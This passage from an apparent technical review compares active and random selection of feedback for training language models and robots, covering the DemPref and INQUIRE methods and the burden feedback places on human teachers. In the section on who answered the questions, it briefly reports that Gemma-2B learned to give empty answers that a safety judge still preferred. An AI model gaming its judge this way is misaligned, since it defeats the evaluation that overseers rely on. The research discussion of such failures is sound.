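Random selection won every time. On the instruction task, active selection left the model about where it had started. Across all 27 combinations of task, judge and model, active selection had the higher average win rate in ten, all of which used one of the other three judges. It also took about 181 seconds per round of selection and training, compared with nine seconds for random selection. Active selection brought no reliable improvement here, though the extra three minutes might be worthwhile if they saved hours of expert labelling.

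The researchers also used seven standard benchmarks to check whether training had damaged the models' general abilities. They found one possible advantage for active selection. On the harmlessness task with the safety judge, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 points of accuracy with random selection and none with active selection.

This advantage looks unreliable because it may come down to a few unlucky runs. Each setting had three runs, so a single run collapsing by 30 points would explain an average loss of about 10 points with a standard deviation of 16. Random selection lost more than nine points in six settings, and active selection did so in three. In one of those three, only active selection led to a collapse. Oh and colleagues reasonably conclude that active selection may reduce the risk for fragile models, but that this doesn't justify using it by default.

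### Evidence that choosing helps

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, reach a more favourable conclusion with a rule that looks for close pairs. Their aim is to predict correctly which answer people prefer in every pair. For each pair, the system estimates the difference in reward and how far off that estimate could be. It then asks about the pair with the highest score:

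$$\text{score} = \text{margin of error} - |\text{estimated difference}|$$

Suppose one pair has an estimated difference of 2.0 with a margin of error of 1.5, and another has a difference of 0.2 with a margin of 0.6. The first scores −0.5 because the same answer stays ahead even at the lowest plausible difference, 0.5. The second scores 0.4 because either answer could still be better. The system asks about the second pair, even though the first has the larger margin of error. Several older methods would ask about the first pair.

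In one theoretical case, there are d unrelated pairs and all but one have a clear winner. An older method that spreads its questions over all the pairs needs about d/ε² answers, where ε is the difference between the two options in the close pair. The new rule needs about d + 1/ε² because it stops asking about the clear pairs. With 100 pairs and a difference of 0.1, that is 200 answers instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that people answer according to the choice model.

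Zhao and Jun tested the rule on Anthropic's public dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers. They kept a small language model fixed and trained only a linear reward on top of it, with 50 labels per batch. Averaged over 50 runs, their rule predicted held-out choices more accurately than random selection and four active methods. A rule that always picked the closest pair learned slowly at first but later almost caught up.

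They then used the learned rewards to pick the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models scored the chosen answers, and the new rule did better on average than all five alternatives, though some confidence intervals included zero. Smaller gains are expected here because ordering two nearly equal answers correctly improves accuracy but adds little reward. The researchers didn't train a language model with these rewards, so the result doesn't directly contradict Oh and colleagues.

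The second positive result does involve training language models. In *COACT*, Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) have a model answer each question eight times. They pair the most common final answer, which they treat as correct, with the least common, which they treat as wrong. GPT-5, with access to the reference answers, then checks 300 of these pairs per round. Some come from questions where the model's answers disagree most, and others from questions where its answers are consistent but the question is unlike any it has verifiably got right. The second group was well chosen, since between 83 and 87 per cent of its pairs had the wrong answer marked as correct. The model also trains on the consistent pairs that GPT-5 didn't check and writes itself new questions.

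The table shows accuracy after four rounds on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and physics (WebInstruct). The "least confident" rule picks pairs where the model's preference is weak and its answers are unpredictable.

| Model and test | Before training | Random | Least confident | CoAct's selection only | Full CoAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, GSM8K | 23.5 | 34.6 | 39.4 | 36.4 | 43.6 |
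| Llama3-8B, MATH | 4.6 | 12.1 | 13.1 | 12.0 | 14.5 |
| Llama3-8B, WebInstruct | 7.7 | 9.6 | 14.9 | 13.5 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 88.4 | 93.6 | 94.6 | Not tested | 94.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 69.2 | 70.9 | 70.2 | Not tested | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, WebInstruct | 35.9 | 44.1 | 52.5 | Not tested | 54.0 |

CoAct's full method beat random selection on every test, but its choice of questions explains only part of the gain. On GSM8K, Llama scored less than two points higher with CoAct's selection alone than with random selection, and nine points higher with the full system. On MATH, selection alone gave no improvement. The rest of the gain came from the model's own labels and the new questions. The older least-confident rule provides better evidence for active selection, since it beat random selection on five of the six tests with the same number of checked labels.

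### Opposite rules under the same name

Part of the conflict probably comes from the selection rules. Oh and colleagues chose the pairs with the largest difference according to the model, while Xu and colleagues describe the opposite, choosing the pairs where the model was least confident. Both teams trace their rule to a 2024 paper by Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues.

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, compared several rules on the same data. A small language model guessed which of two answers each of many fictional people would prefer, and each rule then chose 20 per cent of the guesses to replace with the true preference. A score of 100 means that the resulting labels contain no error. These are the scores for one of the four main datasets:

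| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| No guesses replaced | 81.9 |
| Most certain preferences | 82.9 |
| Random | 85.5 |
| Least certain predictions | 86.8 |
| Disagreement between models, plus varied prompts | 87.0 |
| Likely errors, as estimated by three other models | 90.4 |

The rule that favoured preferences the model was already confident about did worse than random selection on all four datasets, and the other three rules did better. When a model is confident about a preference, it is often right, so the true label changes little. This measure especially disadvantages the certainty rule because it counts only corrected labels. Oh and colleagues' rule was also slightly different from the certainty rule, because they selected uncertain prompts before looking for large differences. Still, the comparison suggests that their negative result applies to one kind of active selection, and they acknowledge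 that they tested only one.

The best rule in the table also had outside help, since three other language models estimated where the small one was wrong. Its advantage lasted through training. Training a model on its labels gave 75 to 86 per cent of the average improvement in predicting preferences that training on every true label gave, compared with 40 to 49 per cent for the rule based on uncertain predictions.

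### Strong models and good candidates

Oh and colleagues suggest two other reasons why random selection did so well. One is that modern language models have already learned so much that they need little adjustment, whichever pairs they train on. Xu and colleagues' results support this only in part. On GSM8K, where Qwen3-4B already scored 88 per cent, all the methods finished within 1.3 points of each other, while Llama's results spanned nine points. But on WebInstruct, the least-confident rule beat random selection by 8.4 points with Qwen, the stronger model, and by 5.3 with Llama. The benefit of choosing pairs seems to depend on how much the model still has to learn about the particular task, rather than on its general strength.

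The other suggested reason is that pairs written by the model in training are already informative, so a random sample contains plenty of good questions. This fits the line and circle examples, since choosing questions adds little when most of them are useful. However, Oh and colleagues didn't vary the quality of the pairs to test the idea. Xu and colleagues also used answers from the model in training, and selection made a clear difference on some of their tests, so good candidates may reduce the benefit of choosing but don't always remove it.

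The two studies also differ in what a model can learn from the labels. A mathematics answer is right or wrong, and a model may be consistently wrong about one type of problem. Preferences about tone or helpfulness may show up in almost any pair of answers, which would make random pairs more useful.

### Close questions and wrong assumptions

Noisy answers can also waste carefully chosen questions. With β at 1, it takes roughly 100 times as many answers to tell which option is better when they differ by a tenth of a point as when they differ by a full point. This may be why always choosing the closest pair started slowly in Zhao and Jun's study. It can't explain the failure Oh and colleagues report, because their rule chose pairs that looked far apart.

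A wrong model of the teacher is a more plausible cause there, because the rule relied on the language model's implicit rewards, which are unreliable early in training. If those rewards are wrong, active selection concentrates on the wrong pairs, while random selection is unaffected. In Mehta and Losey's simulation, where the robot's model of the teachers was roughly right, chosen questions beat random ones.

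People may prefer chatbot A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no single set of scores can fit those preferences. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (Roy, Ren and Yu, 2026) allows for this when learning which language model to use for each prompt. Its method finds the scores that come closest to the observed choices and corrects for some of the remaining error. With 20 models there are 190 possible pairs, and comparing them all equally often uses many answers on models that are clearly not the best. On three public collections of comparisons, choosing pairs by uncertainty identified the best models with significantly fewer comparisons than uniform sampling. Finding the best of a fixed list is a narrower problem than training a model to write better answers, and it offers more opportunity to skip useless questions.

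### Who answered the questions?

In all the experiments that trained a language model on the chosen labels, the labels came from AI judges, reference answers or synthetic preferences. A judge with the correct answer to a mathematics problem can settle a close case where a person would have to guess. The gains that Xu and colleagues found may therefore be smaller with human labellers.

AI judges can also reward the wrong thing. In one of the runs by Oh and colleagues, Gemma-2B gradually stopped answering. After 500 steps, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the safety judge preferred them to the original model's answers more than 70 per cent of the time. Neither selection rule can be expected to fix such a judge, and a higher win rate from it would not show which rule had selected better questions.

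Zhao and Jun used a dataset of existing preferences with one fixed label per pair, so nobody answered questions as the system chose them. Ding and colleagues asked 13 people to rank finished answers without knowing which method had produced them. On 96 selected cases, the raters ranked the model trained with the best selection rule above the one trained with random selection (an average rank of 2.3 out of 4, compared with 2.7). But they were judging how well the answers suited fictional people with synthetic preferences.

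## How should passive and active feedback be combined?

Methods that combine passive and active feedback usually collect demonstrations first, then ask people to make comparisons chosen by the system. Even one demonstration can rule out many candidate rewards, and well-chosen comparisons can then resolve details it leaves unclear. This order is a sensible default, but the mathematical argument for it has gaps. It also works less well when the demonstrations are misleading, so some newer methods determine which parts of a demonstration to trust before asking any questions.

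### DemPref, step by step

DemPref, the algorithm that Bıyık and colleagues built around this order, works as follows:

1. The teacher gives one or more demonstrations, and the robot doesn't influence them.
2. The robot turns the demonstrations into a belief by Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning.
3. It scores each candidate comparison by its expected information gain minus its cost to the teacher.
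4. If even the best score is negative, the robot stops and keeps its current belief.
5. Otherwise it asks the best question, updates its belief and returns to step 3.

Suppose the coffee robot starts with equal belief in reward A (protect the laptop) and reward B (speed), β is 1, and the robot asks a question only if it expects to gain more than 0.1 bits of information from the answer. The teacher demonstrates the detour, which raises the belief in A to 0.88. Asking the teacher to choose between the detour and the straight route would now provide an expected 0.21 bits, so the robot asks. If the teacher picks the detour, the belief rises to 0.98. Asking again would provide only 0.04 bits, so the robot stops. If the teacher picks the straight route, the belief falls back to 0.50 and the robot keeps asking.

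The robot can treat one kind of feedback as more reliable than the other. In most of their experiments, Bıyık and colleagues gave demonstrations a β of 0.02 and comparisons a β of 1, so a point of reward counted one-fiftieth as much in a demonstration as in a comparison.

The cost can represent anything that makes a question burdensome, such as the time it takes to answer or the number of similar questions the teacher has already seen. But the robot subtracts this cost from a number of bits, so the designer has to decide how many bits a minute of the teacher's time is worth.

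### Should demonstrations always come first?

Bıyık and colleagues offer a proof that demonstrations followed by questions provide at least as much information as the same steps in reverse. Let D be the demonstrations, q* the answers to questions the robot chose after seeing them, and q̃ the answers to questions it chose without them. The proof depends on this inequality:

$$I(w; D) + I(w; q^* \mid D) \;\geq\; I(w; D) + I(w; \tilde q \mid D)$$

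The left side is the total information when the demonstrations come first, and the right side is the total when they come last. The demonstrations contribute the same amount to both, but the questions should contribute more on the left because the robot chose them based on what the demonstrations had left uncertain.

With a single question, the inequality holds by definition, since the robot picks the most informative question given the demonstrations. It also holds if the robot plans its whole series of questions optimally, because an optimal plan could ignore the demonstrations and ask the questions it would have chosen without them. But DemPref chooses questions greedily, one at a time, and the best first question may not belong to the best pair of questions.

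For example, suppose the coffee robot's owner may or may not care about the laptop, and may or may not care about a bystander. The four combinations are equally likely, so the robot starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. It can ask two comparison questions, which the owner always answers correctly. One available question tests whether the laptop matters, and another tests whether the bystander does. Four more each test one combination, such as "both matter", against the other three. A demonstration points to the right combination half the time and to each wrong one a sixth of the time.

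| | Questions first | Demonstration first |
|---|---|---|
| First question | Does the laptop matter? (1 bit) | Is the demonstrated combination right? (1 bit) |
| Second question | Does the bystander matter? (1 bit) | If it was wrong, is it this one of the other three? (0.46 bits on average) |
| Uncertainty at the end | None | 0.33 bits on average |

After the demonstration, the robot assigns the demonstrated combination a probability of 50 per cent, so checking it yields 1 bit of information, while asking about the laptop yields only 0.92. The greedy robot checks it, and a third of the time it ends with two combinations it can't tell apart. If it had planned both questions together, it would have asked about the laptop and the bystander and always identified the right combination. The example is contrived, and the loss from choosing questions greedily may be small in practice, but the theorem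 does not hold in general for a greedy robot like DemPref.

The proof also assumes that the teacher would give the same demonstration no matter when they gave it. But someone who has just watched 15 pairs of movements may demonstrate differently because they have learned what the arm can do, noticed a preference they had never thought about, or become tired.

Bıyık and colleagues suggest that the result extends to passive sources in general, but it can't extend in this form to corrections, because a person pushes the robot's arm in response to what the robot is doing at the time. Mehta and Losey credited the success of corrections in their simulations to this timing. If a robot collected all its corrections before asking any questions, people couldn't correct what it had learned from their answers.

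### When should the questions stop?

In a second theorem, about step 4, Bıyık and colleagues argue that the robot should stop if, and only if, its best question has a negative score. The "only if" part is clearly right. If some question has a positive score, asking it and then stopping is better on average than stopping immediately.

The proof of the other direction has a gap. It shows that no list of further questions can provide more information than the sum of what each question would provide now. So if each question's cost exceeds the information it would provide now, the same is true of the whole list. This is correct for a list fixed in advance, but DemPref chooses each question based on earlier answers, and an answer can make another question much more informative.

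Suppose the owner cares about only one of four objects on the table, and wants the cup to pass either to its left or its right. A question with four options would reveal which object matters, providing 2 bits at a cost of 2.2. A comparison between passing left and right of one object costs 0.5. It would provide 1 bit if the robot knew that this object mattered, but until then it provides only 0.25 bits, because three times in four the owner has no preference and picks at random. Each question alone provides less information than it costs, so DemPref stops. But asking the four-option question and then a comparison about the object that matters would provide 3 bits at a cost of 2.7.

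Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness elsewhere in the paper, as their reason for offering no guarantee for greedy questions.

In simulations of four tasks, the rule stopped close to the best moment, measured by total information gained minus total cost. However, the researchers had first used 100 simulated teachers to set the cost so that the score would reach zero at about the time learning levelled off. They then tested the rule on 100 others. The results show that the rule can detect when further questions would add little information, but the costs weren't based on measurements of human effort.

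A stopping rule also depends on the robot's belief being roughly right. If the demonstration and the first answer in the coffee example were both mistakes, the robot would stop asking questions while 98 per cent sure of the wrong reward.

### What one demonstration is worth

To test whether demonstrations help, Bıyık and colleagues simulated a teacher who gave zero, one or three of them before answering comparison questions. They measured how closely the weights in the robot's belief matched the true weights in direction. The table shows how many questions a robot without a demonstration needed to match a robot given one demonstration and ten answers.

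| Task | Questions needed without a demonstration | Three demonstrations compared with one |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 30 | Better, but only during the first ten questions |
| Lunar Lander | 35 | Better |
| Fetch robot arm | 20 | Worse |

One demonstration therefore saved between 10 and 25 questions. The exact savings are uncertain because the researchers ran each setting only eight times. They also describe runs of 25 questions, so the figures of 30 and 35 must come from longer runs or extrapolation.

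On the Fetch task, three demonstrations were still better than none. Bıyık and colleagues explain that good demonstrations are harder to produce for the arm, so the extra ones concentrated the belief further from the true reward. Three demonstrations with the same flaw also count as separate evidence for the wrong weights, and the questions that follow have to correct that error before they can add anything. The researchers recommend one demonstration as a reliable choice.

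A demonstration can also remain useful after the questions begin. In an earlier version of DemPref, Palan and colleagues tried a method they call iterated correction, in which the robot shows the teacher's demonstration alongside two new trajectories and the teacher ranks all three. The top-ranked trajectory takes the demonstration's place in the next question, so there is always at least one reasonable option to compare against.

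This helped most when the demonstration was poor. In the driving task, ten such questions were worth more than 25 ordinary ones after a poor demonstration and about 20 after a good one. In Lunar Lander, the figures were about 20 and 15, though the improvement after a good demonstration was not statistically significant. Asking for a full ranking also helped in a separate test without demonstrations, where ranking three options taught the robot as much as picking the best of five.

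### The study with 15 people

Palan and colleagues also had 15 people train a real Fetch robot to reach a goal while keeping its arm low and avoiding a block. Each person used two systems, in varying order. One learned from five demonstrations, which people gave by steering the arm from a keyboard. The other, DemPref, learned from one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers chose these numbers because a simulated robot had learned about equally well from either set of feedback.

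People then watched the robot carry out the task in a slightly different layout. They rated DemPref significantly better at the task and significantly preferred it for future training (p = 0.02 for both). They did not rate it significantly easier to use, even though many had struggled with the keyboard. The wait of about 45 seconds for each question probably contributed, and one person had trouble understanding the comparison questions.

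The robot trained only on demonstrations often didn't try to reach the goal. In several cases, its learned reward gave too much weight to avoiding the block. In one test layout the block was closer to the robot, so the penalty for approaching the goal outweighed the reward for reaching it.

This is good evidence that a mixture can beat demonstrations alone when the controls are awkward. The study had no condition with comparisons alone, so it doesn't show how much the demonstration contributed, and none with random comparisons, so it doesn't show that choosing the comparisons helped. It also chose questions by volume removal, so it doesn't test the version of DemPref that the two theorems describe.

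Bıyık and colleagues compared the two orders of feedback only in simulation, not with people. They used four tasks with 100 random reward functions each. One robot received a demonstration and then asked 15 questions, another asked 15 questions and then received the demonstration, and a third received no demonstration. The third did clearly worse, especially early on. Giving the demonstration first was consistently better than giving it last, but the differences were small. They would probably have been even smaller with more demonstrations, so the researchers used only one. A designer should therefore worry more about getting one decent demonstration than about its timing.

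### Letting the robot choose the type of feedback

DemPref fixes the order of feedback types in advance, whereas INQUIRE chooses a type before every request. INQUIRE can ask for demonstrations, corrections, comparisons or yes-or-no approval (Callaghan, 2023, *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning*). It finds the request of each type with the highest expected information gain, then picks the type with the highest gain. It can also divide each gain by a measure of the teacher's effort before choosing.

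When INQUIRE didn't account for human effort, it mostly arrived at the same order as DemPref. In three of the four simulated tasks, it requested a demonstration first and then almost always comparisons. In the other task, which didn't allow demonstrations, it requested 14 to 18 corrections before switching to comparisons. This supports starting with rich but imprecise feedback, although the first demonstration wasn't passive feedback here because the robot requested it.

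When INQUIRE took effort into account, it requested yes-or-no approval much more often. Callaghan gave a demonstration an effort score of 20, a correction 15, a comparison 10 and a yes-or-no answer 5. INQUIRE divides the information from each type of feedback by the logarithm of its effort score, so a demonstration needs only 1.9 times as much information as a yes-or-no answer to be chosen, although its score is four times as high.

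The logarithm also makes the choice depend on the units of cost. If the designer multiplied every cost by ten, the demonstration would need only 1.4 times as much information, even though the relative effort would be the same. A simple ratio of information to cost would avoid this. Callaghan gives the costs as an example and did not measure them in people.

On average, INQUIRE learned better than DemPref and than systems that used only one type of feedback. Its advantage was clearest when the robot had to make all 20 requests from the same starting position. DemPref still collected three demonstrations in that case, and they were nearly identical. The comparison put DemPref at some disadvantage, because it used volume removal and three demonstrations, which had already proved too many on the Fetch task.

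The simulated teachers also made demonstrations look more useful than they may be in practice. They gave the best response they could find to every request, and INQUIRE used the same β for every type of feedback. Real people who struggle with a joystick may still choose reliably between two clips. If the robot overestimates the quality of their demonstrations, it will overestimate how much it can learn from each one and ask for too many. Callaghan suggests giving each type of feedback its own β.

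In another simulation in the same thesis, a robot learned how to arrange pizza toppings. When the robot represented the reward in the same form as the teacher, demonstrations alone gave near-perfect scores of at least 0.998. Choosing the feedback type by information gain scored between 0.93 and 0.999, and comparisons alone scored between 0.67 and 0.84. With a perfect teacher and no penalty for effort, choosing among types had no advantage over always asking for demonstrations.

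Eleven people later taught simulated robots that chose the type of feedback in this way. In the pizza task, a robot that learned only how much each feature mattered kept asking for demonstrations. A second robot, which also learned the ideal value of each feature, started with demonstrations and then favoured comparisons. In Lunar Lander, the first robot asked for corrections and then comparisons, and its performance fell during the session. Both robots used the same rule to choose requests, so the study can't show whether that rule works better for people than a fixed order.

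### Do more types make a better reward?

Combining types of feedback had inconsistent results in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025), although in theory every extra type adds evidence. The researchers simulated six types: ratings from one to ten, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons between descriptions. A description gives a score to a whole group of similar situations and actions. For each type, they trained a separate reward model on 10,000 examples and used it to train agents in ten simulated environments, including walking robots and motorway driving.

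No single type of feedback worked best in every environment. The two kinds of description generally worked best and remained effective despite errors, but demonstrations worked best for a swimming robot. Comparisons are the standard choice for this kind of training, but other types matched or beat them across the environments.

The researchers combined the feedback types by averaging the predictions of all six reward models. For one running robot, the combination matched the best single type. For one of the walking robots, it did no better than the average single type, and sometimes worse. Giving more weight to models with more certain predictions did not reliably solve this problem. Early tests suggested that a few well-chosen types work better together than all six.

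Averaging is a crude way to combine evidence, because including a poor model makes the result worse than using a good one alone. A shared belief with a suitable β for each feedback type would at least give more weight to the more reliable feedback. The comparison between types also ignores effort, since a person would need far longer to give 10,000 demonstrations than 10,000 comparisons. The simulated descriptions gave the true average reward of each group, which few people could state. Metz and colleagues also fixed the data in advance, so the robot never chose what to ask.

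### Using passive data to find out what matters

Passive feedback can also show which features belong in the reward, before the robot has any belief about their weights. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) let 25 people design signals for a small household robot, such as the sound and head movement it makes when it finds a lost item. People could browse up to 100 options at a time and try any of them on the robot. Nobody asked them to judge the options, but the ones they tried had evidently caught their interest.

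The system learned features from this browsing by treating options a person tried as similar to each other and different from those the person ignored. A new group of 42 people then ranked signals, and the researchers used each person's rankings to learn a weighted sum of the features for that person. They did the same with features learned without the browsing data and compared the results. Features that used the browsing data gave the best results in 13 of 15 tests, which varied the type of signal (sound, video or head movement) and the number of features.

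This division of labour suits both kinds of data. Browsing is a weak guide to what one person wants, because people also try odd options out of curiosity, but it can show which differences people notice. Ranking then shows which of those differences a particular person cares about. The method may work less well with people who already know the robot, because they have less reason to explore. The researchers also did not test the features with active questions, because they chose signals for ranking by their similarity to ones the first group had designed, not by how informative the answers would be.

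### Aiming questions at what the demonstrations missed

DemPref gives equal weight to everything it learns from a demonstration, even though a teacher may have been careful about the laptop and forgotten the bystander. Suppose the teacher's path happened to pass near the bystander and made the robot 88 per cent sure, wrongly, that closeness is fine. A robot with no view either way might expect to gain 0.47 bits from a question about this, but this robot would expect only 0.21, so it would be less likely to ask about its mistake.

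Merker and colleagues proposed a remedy. The robot first examines how much each feature varies across the demonstrations to detect which ones the teacher conveyed poorly. It also asks a language model ten times whether each feature is relevant to the task and takes the majority answer. It then rebuilds its belief according to these results:

| Feature | Expected weight | How sure the robot is |
|---|---|---|
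| Conveyed well | As learned from the demonstrations | As sure as before |
| Conveyed poorly | Zero | Not at all, so answers alone set the weight |
| Irrelevant | Zero | Fairly sure, depending on how often the language model called it irrelevant |

The robot still picks the question with the highest information gain. Most of its uncertainty now concerns the poorly conveyed features, so it asks about them without needing a special rule.

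The robot can also tell the person which feature it is uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop, and ask them to focus on it when comparing. It then treats the answer as evidence about that feature alone by setting β to zero for all the others.

Merker and colleagues simulated an arm carrying a utensil near a stove and an arm carrying coffee near a laptop. Each scene had four features that mattered and four that didn't. The simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations while ignoring one or two of the four that mattered. Across 20 such cases, the rebuilt belief led to 13.0 per cent more reward on average than standard active learning after five questions and 11.3 per cent more after ten. The largest gain, 30.8 per cent, came after four questions in the stove scene, when the teacher had ignored both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them. The averages are a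 better guide to what to expect, since 30.8 per cent is the best result across many cases and numbers of questions.

In a further test, a robot that set aside the irrelevant features but kept its misleading belief about the poorly conveyed ones did better than the standard method but worse than the full version. This suggests that both steps contribute to the gain. But if the robot mistakes a well-conveyed feature for a poorly conveyed one, it discards good evidence and starts at a disadvantage until new answers replace that evidence.

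In a final simulation, the robot learned to carry a knife through a kitchen with a cat on the counter, and the researchers ran the chosen movements on a real arm. After ten questions, the robot using standard active learning still brought the knife closer to the cat or the stove, whichever the demonstrations had neglected. With the rebuilt belief, the robot kept the knife away from both. When the demonstrations had neglected only the blade's direction, the two methods produced similar movements, because the blade's direction differed between almost any two trajectories.

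In simulation, when the teacher had neglected only one feature, the explanations helped at first, but performance declined as the questions continued. Every answer concerned the neglected feature, so its weight kept growing. Because the overall size of the weights is capped, the other weights shrank. The robot learned that distance from the bystander matters, but not how much it matters compared with the laptop.

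Twelve people then answered ten questions in each of several tasks, with and without the rebuilt belief and the explanations. The rebuilt belief and the explanations both significantly improved the learned reward, about equally when used alone and most when combined. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and lowered participants' workload rating from about 25 to 17 out of 100, but participants did not significantly prefer the versions with explanations. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features without guidance. This matches the problem in the simulations, and Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instruction as the robot becomes more certain about the neglected feature.

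They also compared the workload ratings with those of 12 other people who had responded to similar explanations by guiding a robot arm by hand. Answering comparisons was rated far less physically demanding (4 versus 32 out of 100). The difference in overall workload (17 versus 24) was not statistically significant.

The study tested the active half of the method more thoroughly than the passive half. A simulated teacher supplied all the demonstrations. The researchers told the robot which feature that teacher had neglected, and told participants what the robot should take into account. A person who ignores the bystander while demonstrating may not mind how close the cup comes, in which case the robot would ask about a preference the person had already shown.

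## What does each way of collecting feedback cost the teacher?

Giving feedback burdens a teacher in several ways, and a method that reduces one burden can add another. With active questions, people don't have to move the robot or think up examples, but they do have to watch clips, give up some control and guess what the robot has already learned.

### What a count of questions leaves out

Researchers usually measure a teacher's effort by the number of questions the system asked. For the owner of the coffee robot, that number hides at least six costs:

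- time, including time spent watching the robot or waiting for it
- mental load, such as keeping two clips in mind
- physical effort and skill, as in steering a heavy arm past a laptop
- interruption, when the robot asks while the owner is cooking
- loss of control over what to teach and in what order
- keeping track of what the robot has learned, to know what to show next and when to stop

Time alone shows how misleading the count can be. Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, had 18 people teach a humanoid robot called Simon to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour a soft drink. After two demonstrations of each skill, Simon asked two questions. For the cereal, it made a pouring movement and asked whether that was right. For the salt, it moved its hand to a new position and asked for a demonstration from there. For the drink, it asked about a feature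 of the task, such as whether it could pour from different heights. These are the average times in seconds:

| What Simon asked for | Asking | Answering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A verdict on a movement | 14.1 | 3.3 | 17.4 |
| A demonstration | 7.4 | 24.1 | 31.4 |
| An answer about a feature | 9.6 | 7.2 | 16.7 |

Each row counts as one question. A demonstration took people seven times as long to give as a verdict, but less than twice as long once Simon's time is included, because people had to watch the whole movement before they could judge it. In Callaghan's example effort scores, a demonstration takes four times as much effort as a yes-or-no answer, which falls between these two ratios. Which ratio is right depends on whether watching counts as work. A faster robot would change the totals without making any question easier to answer.

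### Which questions come naturally?

Cakmak and Thomaz also studied what people ask when they are the learners. Twelve people watched videos of four simple tasks, such as stacking coloured circles in a certain order, then asked the experimenter questions before trying the tasks themselves. They asked about 41 questions each in roughly 25 minutes. Of these, 82 per cent were about a feature of the task, such as whether the top circle had to be green, 14 per cent were about whether an action was right, and only 4 per cent were requests for a demonstration. Most questions needed only a yes or no, and people often held up an object or acted out a movement to clarify what they meant.

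Thirteen of the 18 people who taught Simon ranked feature questions as the smartest kind of question, and 11 ranked requests for demonstrations as the least smart. Ten found verdicts the easiest to give, but the differences in ease were not statistically significant.

Feature questions are attractive for reward learning because the robot can ask about one of the weights directly, such as whether the laptop matters, instead of inferring it from many comparisons. But the owner has to understand which feature the robot means. The experimenter had to repeat Simon's feature questions for several participants, and a yes-or-no answer sometimes left out something important. One person answered yes but noted in the survey that this was true only for a full box of cereal.

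The questions people like to ask may not be the easiest for them to answer. Cakmak and Thomaz also wrote all of Simon's questions in advance and always paired each kind with the same skill, so some of the differences between kinds of question may come from the pouring tasks.

### How the controls change the cost

How hard it is to give a demonstration depends heavily on the controls. In a study by Vanc and colleagues, eight people who taught a robot rated the mental demand of guiding the arm by hand at 1.7 out of 7, compared with 3.9 for the joystick. Frustration was also lower, at 2.1 compared with 3.6. The joystick required the least physical effort, but people had to break each movement into separate shifts and turns and remember which button did what. All eight called hand guidance the easiest method, although two preferred a third option, steering the arm with hand gestures.

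*DexDirect* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for robots with dexterous hands. Overall workload scored 2.0 when people guided the arm directly, compared with 3.1 and 3.8 for two methods of remote control. Mental demand scored 1.8, compared with 3.2 for the easier of the two remote methods. People had to push the arm, but they did not have to translate their own movements into the robot's directions and correct the result by eye.

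Timing a single demonstration also underestimates the teacher's effort, because a demonstration that fails may have to be repeated. When Vanc and colleagues' robot replayed demonstrations of wrapping a cable, it succeeded only 58 per cent of the time after hand guidance and 53 per cent after joystick control. Practice helps, since later attempts were usually smoother and more reliable. Hand guidance also requires a teacher who can reach and move the robot, which rules out some of the people who might most want an assistive arm.

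A correction should take less effort than a demonstration because the teacher only changes the part that went wrong. However, the teacher has to notice the problem and judge when to start and stop correcting. *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)²* (2025), a study of teaching long tasks, found that non-experts had difficulty with this timing when they used a system that allowed local corrections. They often kept correcting until the end of the task, and five of the 16 participants mentioned the timing difficulty in their comments. A correction that runs to the end takes nearly as much effort as demonstrating the rest of the task.

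### Four kinds of feedback, 144 people

Koppol and colleagues compared the burden of different kinds of feedback in an online study. Half of their 144 participants worked on landing a simulated spacecraft upright between two flags, and the other half on captions for photographs. Everyone gave four kinds of feedback, five times each:

- demonstrating, by flying the lander with a keyboard or typing a one-word caption
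- giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a flight or a caption
- comparing two flights or two captions and picking the better one
- marking the best stretch of a flight with a slider, or the parts of a photograph that best justified its caption

The researchers measured mental load in two ways. Participants rated their own effort and pressed a key whenever a coloured circle on the screen turned pink. A slower reaction suggests that the main task is taking up more of the participant's attention.

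| Measure | Lander | Captions |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rated effort | Marking | Marking |
| Longest time | Marking, then comparing | Marking |
| Reaction to the circle | Slower when demonstrating than when giving thumbs | Fastest when marking |
| Highest confidence in answers | Demonstrating and thumbs | Demonstrating |
| Favourite kind | Demonstrating | Thumbs |

Marking did worst on almost every measure. People found it the most frustrating, the most needlessly complex and the hardest to use in both tasks. Demonstrating and giving thumbs were generally the least demanding. But the reaction test suggests that marking took the least attention in the caption task. Koppol and colleagues think people may have reacted faster because they spent longer on marking and so had more chances to attend to the circle. The evidence against marking is therefore how long it took and how people felt about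 it.

Comparisons were less convenient than robotics researchers often assume. In the lander task, picking the better of two flights took significantly longer than flying the lander, and people were less confident in the result. They had to watch two videos, and the difference wasn't always obvious. Koppol and colleagues had expected feedback with more possible responses to be harder to give, but this didn't hold for demonstrations, which had by far the most. The researchers suggest that people flying a lander don't think about all the other flights they could have made.

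These demonstrations were unusually easy to give, though. Flying a lander with four keyboard controls, or typing a word, takes much less skill than steering a seven-jointed arm. The study also didn't measure how demanding corrections are. Koppol and colleagues' taxonomy groups corrections with marking, but participants only did marking. Pushing a robot away from a laptop may feel quite different from setting both ends of a slider.

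The study also compared forms of feedback, but it did not compare passive and active collection. The researchers requested all the feedback and prepared the flights by hand, so no learner chose the questions.

### Teaching with and without questions

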